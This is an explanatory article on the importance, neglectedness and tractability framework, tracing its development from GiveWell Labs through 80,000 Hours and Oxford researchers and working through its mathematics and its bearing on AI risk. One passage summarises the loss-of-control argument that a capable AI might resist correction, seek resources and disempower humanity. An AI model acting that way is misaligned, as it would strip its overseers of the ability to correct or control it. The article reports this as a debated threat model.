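# The importance, neglectedness and tractability framework and how it favored AI risk

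## What is the framework, and what question was it built to answer?

The importance, neglectedness and tractability (ITN) framework is a method for comparing social problems by how much good one more person or one more dollar would do for each. Its users ask how much better the world would be without a problem (importance), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness), and how much progress further resources could bring (tractability). They apply it to problems as different as malaria, factory farming and AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe).

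The framework comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The people who shaped the framework worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, the funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Many of them came to regard AI risk as one of the world's most pressing problems when very few people worked on it.

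### The value of one more person or dollar

The framework was built to help people decide where their career or donations would do the most good. *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, a 2013 article by 80,000 Hours, gives two examples of why finding the biggest problem is not enough to answer this. A perpetual motion machine would supply free energy forever, but nobody can build one, so a lifetime spent trying would achieve nothing. And when a paramedic is already giving a patient CPR, a bystander who pushes the paramedic aside to take over does no good, however great the patient's need.

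Real problems can fall short for the same reasons. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes childhood immunisation as an extremely effective way to improve global health, but unlikely to be the best choice for a new donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a tiny number of institutes work on its underlying causes, but many scientists believe those causes are very hard to do anything about.

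The donor and the graduate therefore need to know their marginal impact, which is the good done by one more unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of work. This can differ greatly from the average good done by all the resources together. 80,000 Hours explains the difference with malaria nets. At first, people urgently need nets, and each one does a lot of good. As more money comes in, the places with the most malaria get enough nets, and the next batch goes to people at lower risk, so each net prevents less disease. Eventually almost everyone has one, and further spending is useless, even though the average net may have been an excellent purchase.

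Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before. It arises because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example. By one estimate, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved lives in the 2000s for roughly $300 each (in 2025 dollars), whereas the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. The two figures come from different researchers and concern different treatments, so the tenfold gap is rough, but a rise is what we would expect, because organisations such as the vaccine funder Gavi have since taken up most of the cheap vaccination work. Research seems to have diminishing returns too. Four economists found that steady progress in crop yields, medicine and computer chips has required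 more and more effort.

80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase for a while, especially inside a single organisation or when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. For example, a lone researcher with no colleagues, journals or funders may achieve less than the fiftieth person to join the field. But 80,000 Hours expects that returns usually diminish in broad areas, and the framework depends on that expectation. Without it, the amount that others already spend on a problem would be no reason to choose a different one.

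The framework compares causes, or problem areas. A cause is a group of related opportunities to do good, and the people who work on it tend to share knowledge, skills and values. Handing out malaria nets, for example, is one activity within the cause of global health. The choice of cause matters because knowledge and contacts carry over much better between projects in the same field than between fields. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* calls this choice the most important decision a philanthropist makes. Where to draw the boundaries between causes is partly a matter of judgement, and it can affect the result. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" simply because malaria is an especially promising part of the larger field, and that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by redefining it.

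### The three factors in words

Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. It depends on how many individuals the problem affects, how badly and for how long. People judge this poorly without numbers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist who measured how much power phone chargers draw after a BBC journalist advised people to save energy by unplugging them. He estimated that if nobody in Britain ever left one plugged in again, the country would save at most 0.01% of its energy use. Even a completely successful campaign against idle chargers would therefore achieve far less than one that persuaded a tenth of households to insulate their homes. Judgements of importance also depend on moral views, such as whether animals count and how much weight future people deserve, so two people who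 agree on the facts may still rank causes differently.

Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem. Earlier writing called it "uncrowdedness", and 80,000 Hours also spoke of "room for more resources". Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or some twelve times as much per death. An extra dollar may therefore go further on tuberculosis, but the figures don't prove this because they don't account for how promising the research is in each case.

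A problem may also be neglected because everyone who looked at it had good reason to give up, so 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. One such reason is that the people or animals who would benefit have no money and no vote.

Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the hardest of the three to pin down because writers have used it in more than one sense. Informally, it means how easy it is to make progress. 80,000 Hours took a strict view in 2013 and looked for definite interventions with strong evidence behind them, such as randomised trials or a track record. Its current guide also includes long shots, like a campaign for a new law, that have a small but realistic chance of a very large effect. In the formal version of the framework, tractability is the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. A cause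 with no proven methods fails the 2013 test, but it can score fairly well on the formal definition if doubling the effort would bring even a modest chance of a breakthrough. Much of the later argument about AI risk depends on which of these meanings a person has in mind.

Lead poisoning shows how the factors work together. According to Coefficient Giving, it causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, yet before 2024 it received only about $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, around a hundredth of what several diseases with similar death tolls received. There was also evidence that exposure could be reduced. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving launched a dedicated lead programme for these reasons.

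Few causes do so well on every factor, and the framework does not require them to. The factors roughly multiply, so a problem can deserve attention because it is enormous and neglected, even if it looks hard. Coefficient Giving reports that over the past decade it has come to give significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because it found that problems that seem hopeless one year can become tractable a few years later.

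Both organisations use the three factors as stand-ins for what they would like to know, which is how much good a dollar does in each cause. 80,000 Hours explained in 2013 that there was very little data for comparing causes directly, and that building a detailed model too early makes it easy to overlook whatever is hard to quantify. It is much easier to find out how many people work on a problem than to predict what the next one will accomplish. The framework is therefore most useful at an early stage, for deciding which fields deserve a closer look. Anyone choosing a career must also consider personal fit, because the value of a year's work in a field, unlike that of a dollar, depends on who provides it.

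### Effective altruism and its organisations

MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, define effective altruism as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then trying to do it without violating moral constraints. The effective altruism community has tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries, according to its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*. Its members aim for what they call cause neutrality, which means choosing a cause for the good they can do there and not out of personal attachment. They therefore need a method for comparing causes as different as cancer and nuclear war. Most donors never have to make such comparisons, because they choose a cause for other reasons, such as a parent's death from cancer.

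GiveWell looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Two members of its founding group, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007 to run it full-time. GiveWell reports that more than 150,000 donors have since given over $2.6 billion to the organisations and grants it recommends.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, researches and funds a much wider range of causes. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give away over $4 billion.

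80,000 Hours gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford, and named it after the number of hours in a typical working life. Since early 2025, the organization has put most of its effort into helping people work on AI. Coefficient Giving is its largest funder, so any agreement between the two about which causes matter is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

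The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Its philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risks from future technology. Its staff helped 80,000 Hours develop the framework. The institute closed in April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew its remaining contracts.

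### AI risk and longtermism

AI risk here mainly means loss of human control over AI systems and people's misuse of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Its examples of misuse include cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons. From evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, such as operating autonomously. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues for taking loss of control seriously because systems that can pursue long-term goals are commercially valuable, but developers cannot reliably give them the goals they intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched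 on and gains resources, so a very capable one might resist correction and eventually disempower humanity. Sceptics reply that such systems may remain tools with no goals of their own, or that developers will fix the problem anyway while making their products useful.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Such risks matter especially under longtermism, the view that helping future generations is a key moral priority. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if everyone who might have lived afterwards counts too. MacAskill and Pummer mention that the Earth could host around 10 million billion people over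 the next billion years. Taken at face value, that number implies that lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in a billion would be worth ten million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). Importance on this scale can make up for very low tractability, but it also makes many people suspicious of the reasoning. MacAskill and Pummer think people can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give possible future people and how to handle such tiny probabilities. The case for working on AI risk does not depend entirely on settling those questions. Todd points out that a 1% cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is equivalent to saving about 80 million people, even ignoring future generations. That figure is 1% of the present world population, so it assumes a cut of a full percentage point, and it helps the case only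 if extra work on AI risk can reduce the chance of catastrophe by an appreciable fraction of that.

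## Who developed the framework, and how did it change between 2012 and 2017?

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote down the first version of the framework in 2012, to help large donors choose causes. Over the next five years, 80,000 Hours turned his criteria into a checklist for choosing a career, and Owen Cotton-Barratt in Oxford gave them a mathematical form, which 80,000 Hours then used to score problems numerically. Importance and neglectedness kept roughly the same meaning, but the meaning of tractability changed a great deal, in a way that made it much easier for a cause like AI risk to score well.

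### GiveWell Labs and the choice of causes

GiveWell began by looking for individual charities whose programmes researchers had studied rigorously and repeatedly. It also asked whether each charity had "room for more funding", meaning that it could do more of the same work with more money. GiveWell's *Current Research Priorities* (2014) acknowledges that few programmes have been studied this well and that most of those are in health. GiveWell had also argued in a 2009 blog post, *The most important problem may not be the best charitable cause*, that the size of a problem was a poor guide to giving.

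In September 2011, GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, the research programme that later became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2011) described it in *Why GiveWell Labs?* as open to giving opportunities of any form and in any sector. Because its remit was so wide, Labs needed a way to decide where to look first.

On 2 May 2012, Karnofsky published the original version of Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. He thought most big foundations choose their causes "from the heart" and only ask critical questions when they pick projects. Yet he thought the choice of cause probably makes most of the difference to how much good they do. He suggested that a good cause has a large gap between the world as it is and a better world that someone can describe, and that the people who would benefit can't bring about the change by paying for it or pressuring their government. He also suggested that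 it has few other strong funders, and that those it has are getting good results.

The last two qualities are in tension. Karnofsky had heard of a philanthropist who avoided global health because the Gates Foundation was probably already funding the best projects there. He thought this was partly right, but that if strong funders keep finding excellent projects in a field, there may well be more to find. Tractability was not yet a separate item on the list.

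A week later, Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, reduced the test to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". Global catastrophic risks were one of the four causes he put first. Of the 82 foundations Labs had examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats and none on any other potential catastrophe except climate change. The criteria therefore favoured catastrophic risks from the start, though the post didn't mention AI. Karnofsky's main worry was that it is extremely difficult to tell whether a project to prevent an unlikely event has succeeded.

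Tractability appeared in 2013, when GiveWell Labs decided to compare causes. Karnofsky (2013) explained in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* that Labs had first looked for the best projects but found them very hard to judge without knowing their field. Even to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence and whose work GiveWell knew well, the staff had to survey who else funded that kind of research. Labs would now ask three questions about each cause: what the problem is, what people could do about it, and who else is working on it. It wanted causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy".

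GiveWell had already asked whether charities had room for more funding, meaning that they could use more money well. GiveWell Labs extended this question to whole fields by asking whether donors had underinvested in a cause compared with other causes, which would leave it room for more philanthropy. Labs no longer counted a lack of ready-made projects against a cause, because it had come to believe that a funder may have to commit to a field before good projects appear.

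Karnofsky described the change to Luke Muehlhauser in *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, an August 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. GiveWell Labs had replaced "proven, cost-effective, scalable charities" with "important, tractable, non-crowded causes". Its early research aimed to understand each field and paid less attention to whether an approach had been proven to work. GiveWell kept the stricter standard for the charities it recommended to the public.

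### Why Labs relied on neglectedness

Neglectedness was easier to assess than the other factors. *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) is the transcript of a phone call between Karnofsky, Robert Wiblin, Nick Beckstead, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky said that crowdedness was his favourite question in a first investigation of a cause because it was "very answerable". About 20 hours of work and a few conversations with experts were enough to get a good idea of who worked on the cause.

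Christiano wanted more research on the long-run effects of aid and economic growth, which he thought were very important for choosing causes. Karnofsky agreed that they were important but doubted the research would get far. He said he was very unlikely to drop a promising, uncrowded cause because a rough calculation about the distant future favoured another one. This is a good reason to investigate neglectedness first, but it doesn't show that neglectedness deserves more weight than a factor that is harder to measure.

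Even neglectedness was harder to judge than Labs had expected. GiveWell's *Flow-through effects*, from May 2013, advised donors to support a less important issue if it offered far better opportunities, and Karnofsky's companion post on "broad market efficiency" described how hard such opportunities were to find. Labs found that others were already spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids, although people had told it that far-fetched catastrophes were very likely to be neglected. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had closed its biosecurity programme after reporting that US government spending on biodefence had risen from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget. Karnofsky concluded that a cause can sound strange and still be well funded, and that the only way to find out is to check who is working on it.

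GiveWell Labs used its criteria loosely. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) listed seven causes for possible deeper study, including factory farming, criminal justice reform and research on geoengineering, but not AI risk. Malaria control made the list despite its relatively large funding, because parts of the work seemed short of money and even the well-funded parts might still offer very good returns. Karnofsky said the choices involved deep judgement calls, which he didn't expect to formalise fully any time soon. GiveWell didn't multiply the three criteria together, and said in a later post that its most promising causes generally stood out on at least one of them.

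The Copenhagen Consensus, an older model for ranking the world's problems, grew out of a 2004 conference at which nine economists considered where the world should invest an extra $50 billion over four years. According to EA Forum's *Copenhagen Consensus Center*, the economists chose ten problems, commissioned a specialist to write an essay on each, and ranked the problems using estimates of costs and benefits. GiveWell had praised the project early on as the only case it had seen of an independent expert panel trying to identify the most promising philanthropic investments. It is unclear how much Labs took from it beyond the general idea of comparing very different problems. Karnofsky's posts setting out the criteria don't mention it, and Labs relied on conversations and judgement where the economists relied on cost-benefit analysis.

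### Todd's checklist for careers

In an article of 19 December 2013, Benjamin Todd adapted the criteria for people choosing a career. He took the names "important", "tractable" and "uncrowded" from GiveWell Labs. He had also talked to around 100 people about the impact of their careers and looked at how several groups chose causes. These groups included the Copenhagen Consensus and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income.

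The article, from 80,000 Hours, contains a checklist:

- **Importance:** Would progress bring large immediate benefits to lots of people, help with other important causes, or make society more robust and prosperous? Would working on the cause teach us which causes are best?
- **Tractability:** Are there well-defined things to do? Is there trial data, a strong theory that experts accept, or a track record in this area or a similar one?
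- **Crowdedness:** Does society severely undervalue the cause for bad reasons? Are there definite opportunities that nobody is taking?
- **Overall:** Do existing cost-benefit analyses suggest a large return on extra resources?

Todd's demand for strong evidence brought back part of the standard that GiveWell used for charities and Labs had just set aside. Distributing malaria nets easily meets that demand. Supporters of research on how to control an AI system that nobody has built have no trial data, so they would have to rely on theory or on success with similar problems. However, a low mark for tractability didn't rule a cause out, because Todd told readers to look for the best overall combination.

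Todd's treatment of crowdedness was more favourable to unusual causes. His rule of thumb was that if you value a cause ten times more than people in general do, you should expect it to be about ten times more effective than average, other things being equal. The idea is that other people leave good opportunities untouched in areas they don't care about, so someone who gives much more weight than most to animals or future generations would expect to find unusually good opportunities to help them. Todd also passed on a warning from GiveWell that causes that looked uncrowded had often turned out to be much less promising when it investigated them.

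He wanted readers to start with the checklist rather than a detailed estimate of expected value, then try to quantify each factor, and build a full model only if they were studying a cause in depth. Data for detailed estimates was lacking, and he thought outsiders would find them hard to check. He also thought that comparing causes side by side was more reliable than estimating each one alone, and he preferred several partly independent reasons for choosing a cause to one long argument that could fail at any step.

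Todd thanked Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt, Shulman, Jonah Sinick and Seb Farquhar for comments. Beckstead worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shulman worked at MIRI and was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Both had been on the call with Karnofsky four months earlier. Katja Grace, in *Cause prioritization research*, warned that people in the effective altruism movement may hold similar views for social reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Her warning also applies to the framework, since its developers commented on each other's work.

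### How Oxford researchers changed importance and tractability

The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism set up the Global Priorities Project to study how to compare causes. It had one researcher when Grace did her survey. She estimated that the think tanks and nonprofits searching for the highest-priority causes had a combined budget of about $3 million, so a few people could greatly influence the methods.

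80,000 Hours relied on the Oxford groups for its view of importance. Its *Yardsticks* (2014) explained that the organization did no research of its own on how to measure the value of solving a problem and tried to align its views with those of the institute, the Global Priorities Project and its own trustees. It counted short-run benefits such as extra years of healthy life, but found it plausible that effects on future generations mattered more. It thought reducing existential risks was probably the most important way to influence the long-run future, and its best guess was that the worst risks would come from new technology. Under this approach, AI risk could score very highly on importance even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

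Cotton-Barratt contributed the idea of treating tractability as a matter of probability. He was interested in problems of unknown difficulty, such as nuclear fusion. He pointed out that giving every child a laptop is hard, but that we could estimate fairly well what it would take. Nobody knows how much more research fusion needs. People still have to decide how much to spend on it, so they need some way to estimate the chance that extra work will lead to a solution.

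Cotton-Barratt (2014) built a simple model of this choice in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. In the model, the value of extra research is the product of three terms: the benefit of a solution, one divided by the resources spent so far, and a number reflecting the chance of success. These match importance, neglectedness and tractability, respectively. He wrote that he hadn't set out to reproduce the framework and that the match was some evidence for its robustness. It is only modest evidence, because he had commented on Todd's article a year earlier and because the neglectedness term follows from the model's starting assumption that an extra dollar's chance of success is inversely proportional to total past spending.

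The model was meant for work that might permanently solve all or much of a problem, such as the search for a malaria vaccine. Cotton-Barratt contrasted this with handing out bednets, where people already know roughly what each extra net achieves. Nobody can run a trial of a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, so a funder will pay for its discovery only if they accept a reasonable estimate of the chance of success instead of insisting on proof.

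He also argued that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. If a problem might turn out to be easy, even if it might also be extremely hard, uncertainty about how much work it needs will rarely change the estimated value of working on it by more than a factor of about ten. The argument fails for problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and for those that are clearly out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars. Someone who thought it was far too early to do useful work on AI risk could put it in the second group, and the model would then give it a low value.

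His fusion example shows how little evidence the method requires. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have invested 100 times as many resources as today. These figures gave a benefit of $22 for every dollar, which he took as a reason to do a more careful calculation. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* describes a related study by Max Dalton, who estimated that carefully targeted research on neglected diseases could do more good per dollar than the best health programmes then available to donors.

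### The popular version

William MacAskill, Todd's co-founder at 80,000 Hours, brought these ideas to a general audience in *Doing Good Better* (2015). He devoted a chapter to each of five questions: how many people benefit and by how much, whether an activity is effective, whether the area is neglected, what would have happened otherwise, and what the chances of success are. For choosing between causes, he recommended the same three factors in plainer words, according to Shortform's *Effective altruism causes*. He did not change the mathematics. He held that large social programmes need proof before anyone rolls them out, but his separate question about the chances of success also gave readers a way to think about long shots.

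### The scores of 2016 and the revision of 2017

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours published an article by Wiblin that presented its numerical version of the framework. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three-factor framework for focus area selection*, users followed guidelines to score a problem on each factor, assuming that multiplying the three factors gives the rough value of working on it. EA Forum's *ITN framework* notes that 80,000 Hours also changed the factors' names to scale, solvability and neglectedness, and compared "problems", whereas Karnofsky had compared causes.

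Tractability was still the weak point. Users scored it on a qualitative scale, and the scores didn't correspond to definite amounts of progress. To multiply a score by the other factors, users had to assume how much progress each point represented.

In February 2017, 80,000 Hours announced a solution, which was to replace the qualitative score with the formal definition of tractability, the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. A doubling might reduce the damage by 10–100% if progress was easy, but might solve only another 1% if progress was slow. With this definition the units cancel, so the three factors multiply to give the good done per extra person or dollar. 80,000 Hours also decided to count only direct effort when measuring neglectedness, because it had found that counting work that helps by accident was impractical.

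It thanked Cotton-Barratt in particular, and the EA Forum credits him with developing the quantitative version in late 2014. The two definitions differ slightly. His model concerned the chance of solving a problem completely, whereas 80,000 Hours asked what share of it a doubling would solve, so its definition also counts partial progress.

The new question made it possible to compare speculative research with proven programmes on the same scale. For example, the world might spend $10 billion a year on a health problem, and doubling that might solve 10% of what remains. A speculative research field might receive $10 million a year, and doubling that might solve only 1% of its problem. The health programme has far better evidence behind it and scores much higher on tractability. But an extra $10 million would double the research field's funding and solve 1% of its problem, while the same money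 would increase the health budget by only a thousandth and solve about 0.01% of the health problem. If the two problems are equally important, funding the research is much better.

This is a more sensible test than Todd's for someone who wants to know their marginal impact. Strong evidence makes us more confident about what a programme will achieve, but it doesn't mean the programme will achieve more than a promising gamble. However, the new estimates are much harder to check. A trial can show that bednets prevent malaria, but no experiment can show what share of AI risk a doubling of research would remove. If the true figure for the research field in the example were 0.01% instead of 1%, the field would lose its advantage, and its supporters might have no way of finding out.

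## How do the three factors combine into good done per dollar?

The three factors multiply to give the good done by one extra dollar. 80,000 Hours defined each factor as a ratio so that this would work, and the EA Forum writes out the definitions:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

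In the product, the percentage of the problem solved appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way:

> (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

Suppose a disease destroys 10 million years of healthy life each year, so that solving 1% of the problem would save 100,000 healthy years annually. Governments and donors spend $100 million a year on it, and doubling that would solve 5% of the problem, or an average of 0.05% for each 1% of extra spending. An extra $1 million a year is a 1% increase, so it would solve 0.05% of the problem and save 5,000 healthy years annually, at $200 each.

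The terms cancel only if "the problem" and "resources" mean the same thing throughout. 80,000 Hours defines tractability as the share of the remaining problem that doubling the resources would solve, so importance has to be the value of solving what remains. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to mistakes in back-of-the-envelope calculations, describes how easily people use inconsistent definitions. For example, they may measure importance as the value of making key government institutions saner, but measure neglectedness by counting only people who say they work on "improving institutional decision-making". Many others make institutions saner under different job titles, so the estimate of good done per dollar comes out too high.

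### Why neglectedness is one over current resources

Calculus gives a more compact version of the formula. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources that now go to it, and p(r) the share of the problem that r resources would solve. One more dollar solves an extra share p′(R), which is the slope of the curve at today's spending, so its value is I × p′(R). Multiplying and dividing by R splits this into three:

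> I × p′(R) = I × [R × p′(R)] × 1/R

The first term is importance. The middle term is tractability, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. (A small extra amount dr increases resources by the proportion dr/R and solves a share p′(R) × dr, and dividing the share by the proportion gives R × p′(R).) The last term, 1/R, is neglectedness.

Cotton-Barratt (2016) presented this version in his talk *Prospecting for Gold*. He described the middle term as an elasticity, which in economics measures how strongly one quantity responds to a proportional change in another. He admitted that the split is "mathematically trivial" and seems to make a simple expression more complicated, but argued that people can interpret and measure the three parts more easily than the original slope.

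Neglectedness enters the formula as 1/R, where R is the resources already going to the problem. Tractability measures progress per percentage increase in R, and dividing by R converts this into progress per dollar, since a dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a big one.

As the EA Forum contributor finm (2024) explains in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any relationship between resources and progress, so it doesn't prove that neglected problems offer better opportunities. For example, a charity might give $1,000 each to millions of equally poor people, with every gift doing the same good. Doubling a large programme like this helps more people than doubling a small one, so tractability rises in proportion to R and exactly offsets the 1/R. An extra dollar then does the same good however much others have given.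 For such cases, MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder merge tractability and neglectedness into one factor called leverage, which Pablo (2022) describes as the percentage of a problem solved per extra person or dollar.

Neglectedness makes a difference of its own only if tractability stays roughly the same as a field grows. Suppose it is a constant, T. Then R × p′(R) = T, so p′(R) = T/R, and the only curves with this slope have the form

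> p(R) = T × ln R + a constant

where ln is the natural logarithm. These are logarithmic returns. Each doubling of resources solves the same extra share of the problem, T × ln 2, or about 0.69 × T. With any other curve, tractability changes as resources grow, and an estimate made at one level of spending will be wrong at another.

In the disease example, logarithmic returns would mean that the first extra $1 million solves about 0.07% of the problem and the last $1 million before spending doubles solves about 0.04%. The average is 0.05%, so using it for the next dollar understates that dollar's value by about 30%. This percentage is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

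Logarithmic returns also make it easy to distinguish how much the world should spend on a problem from where the next dollar should go. The value of an extra dollar is I × T / R. If people could move money freely between causes, they would do the most good by moving it until the last dollar achieved the same in each, which requires spending in proportion to I × T. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) calls this equalising marginal returns and says that Open Philanthropy uses the three factors where estimating those returns directly is too difficult or error-prone. A problem may deserve a lot of money in total but be a poor choice for the next donor because it already receives so much. Cotton-Barratt's example was climate change, which already gets a lot of attention, though he made an exception for people who have a much better way of making progress on it than the usual ones.

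### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody can draw the curve p(r) for a problem that no one has solved, so the case for logarithmic returns needs a more general argument. Cotton-Barratt made one in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) for problems that people need to solve only once. His examples included nuclear fusion, producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of our values.

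He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. People solve none of the problem until they have spent D on it, and then they solve it completely. But nobody knows D in advance, so their estimate of the chance of success rises gradually with spending.

Cotton-Barratt then considered what to believe about D without knowing it even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test for this degree of ignorance, he suggested that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. Someone this unsure has to spread their probability over several tenfold ranges and has little reason to strongly favour one over its neighbours. A simple approximation is to pick a lowest and a highest plausible difficulty and give every tenfold range between them the same probability. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If x is the lowest plausible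 difficulty and y the highest, then

> chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose the difficulty, D, could be anything from $1 million to $100 billion, and each of the five tenfold ranges in between has the same 20% chance of containing it. The chance of success is then 20% by the time people have spent $10 million, 40% by $100 million and 60% by $1 billion. Doubling total spending anywhere in the range adds about 6 percentage points (ln 2 / ln 100,000).

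An extra $1 million therefore does much more for a neglected problem. It adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of success if people have already spent $10 million on the problem, but less than 0.001 percentage points if they have already spent $10 billion.

Those figures describe what someone would expect before any work began. Someone who has seen a field spend $10 billion without success knows that the problem is not one of the easy ones and should revise the estimate. Only one tenfold range is left, from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the next doubling of spending has a 30% chance of success. After a failed $10 million, four tenfold ranges are left, and the next doubling has a chance of only about 7.5%. The crowded problem is now four times as tractable as the neglected one, which reduces the neglected problem's advantage per dollar from about 1,000 times to 250. This revision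 depends heavily on the assumption that $100 billion is certain to be enough. Many people would instead take $10 billion of failure as a sign that the problem may be impossible.

Cotton-Barratt also suggested a Pareto distribution for someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem. Fallenstein and Mennen had already proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI. It has no upper limit, and the chance that the next dollar brings success is a constant divided by the total spent so far. Tractability then stays constant even after failures. But the distribution also assumes that the problem is certainly solvable and that there is some real chance of success at any minute, which few people would believe about fusion.

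The approximation fails when people know more about a problem. If a project includes a routine part that will cost $1 billion, it can't be finished for $10 million, and doubling that budget achieves nothing by itself. Cotton-Barratt presented the log-uniform model as a starting point for people who don't know where to begin. Logarithmic returns are therefore a reasonable default, but knowledge of how a particular problem works should replace them.

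### From chances of success to value

A chance of success is not yet an amount of good. Most solvable research problems would be solved eventually, so Cotton-Barratt assumed in a second paper, dated 4 December 2014, that extra money mainly brings the solution forward. His simplest formula for the benefit of an extra dollar is

> p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the benefit of having the solution for one year, R is current annual spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. This is the formula behind his estimate that fusion research would return $22 for every dollar. B corresponds to importance, 1/R to neglectedness and p / ln(y/z) to tractability.

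The logarithm explains why Cotton-Barratt thought tractability might matter less than the other factors. If a problem needs 100 times as much work as people have done, ln(y/z) is 4.6. If it needs 10,000 times as much, ln(y/z) is 9.2. A hundredfold mistake about the remaining work therefore only halves the estimate, but one about importance or current spending would change it a hundredfold.

The formula uses annual spending, although the chance of success depends on total spending to date. Cotton-Barratt connected the two by assuming that spending grows at a steady rate. The total is then roughly annual spending divided by the growth rate, so a field growing by 5% a year has spent about 20 times its current annual budget. The growth rate cancels out of the final formula. He also assumed that other funders would not change their plans in response to the extra dollar.

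Some solutions are only useful if they arrive in time. Cotton-Barratt noted this exception in a comment on finm's post, which discusses AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) as a problem of this kind. The neglectedness of such a problem depends on how much people will have spent in total by the deadline, so a problem that looks very neglected today may turn out to be far less so. In the earlier example, $10 million has been spent so far. If others will bring the total to $1 billion before the solution has to be ready, an extra $1 million adds about 0.009 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 0.8.

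finm mainly warns against relying on a single best guess of what a problem will cost to solve. Someone who thinks a problem will take $12 million, and sees that others have put in $10 million, may conclude that another $3 million will solve it. If the cost could be anything from $1 million to $100 billion, the $3 million adds only about two percentage points to the chance of solving it. finm worries that people overestimate in this way how likely they or their community are to make the difference on AI, though few would state the reasoning so plainly. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make work look less valuable than it is. If the guess were $1 billion, an extra $3 million would seem useless, but it would still add the same two points.

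Multiplying best guesses for the three factors can give the wrong answer even when each guess is right on average. finm imagines a box containing a puzzle that is equally likely to pay $1,000 but be practically impossible, or to pay $1 and be trivially easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%, which multiply to $250. The true expected winnings are less than $1, because the large prize is practically impossible to win. People who multiply average importance by average tractability make the same mistake if they think a problem is likely to be hard in the cases where it matters most.

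### From single problems to whole fields

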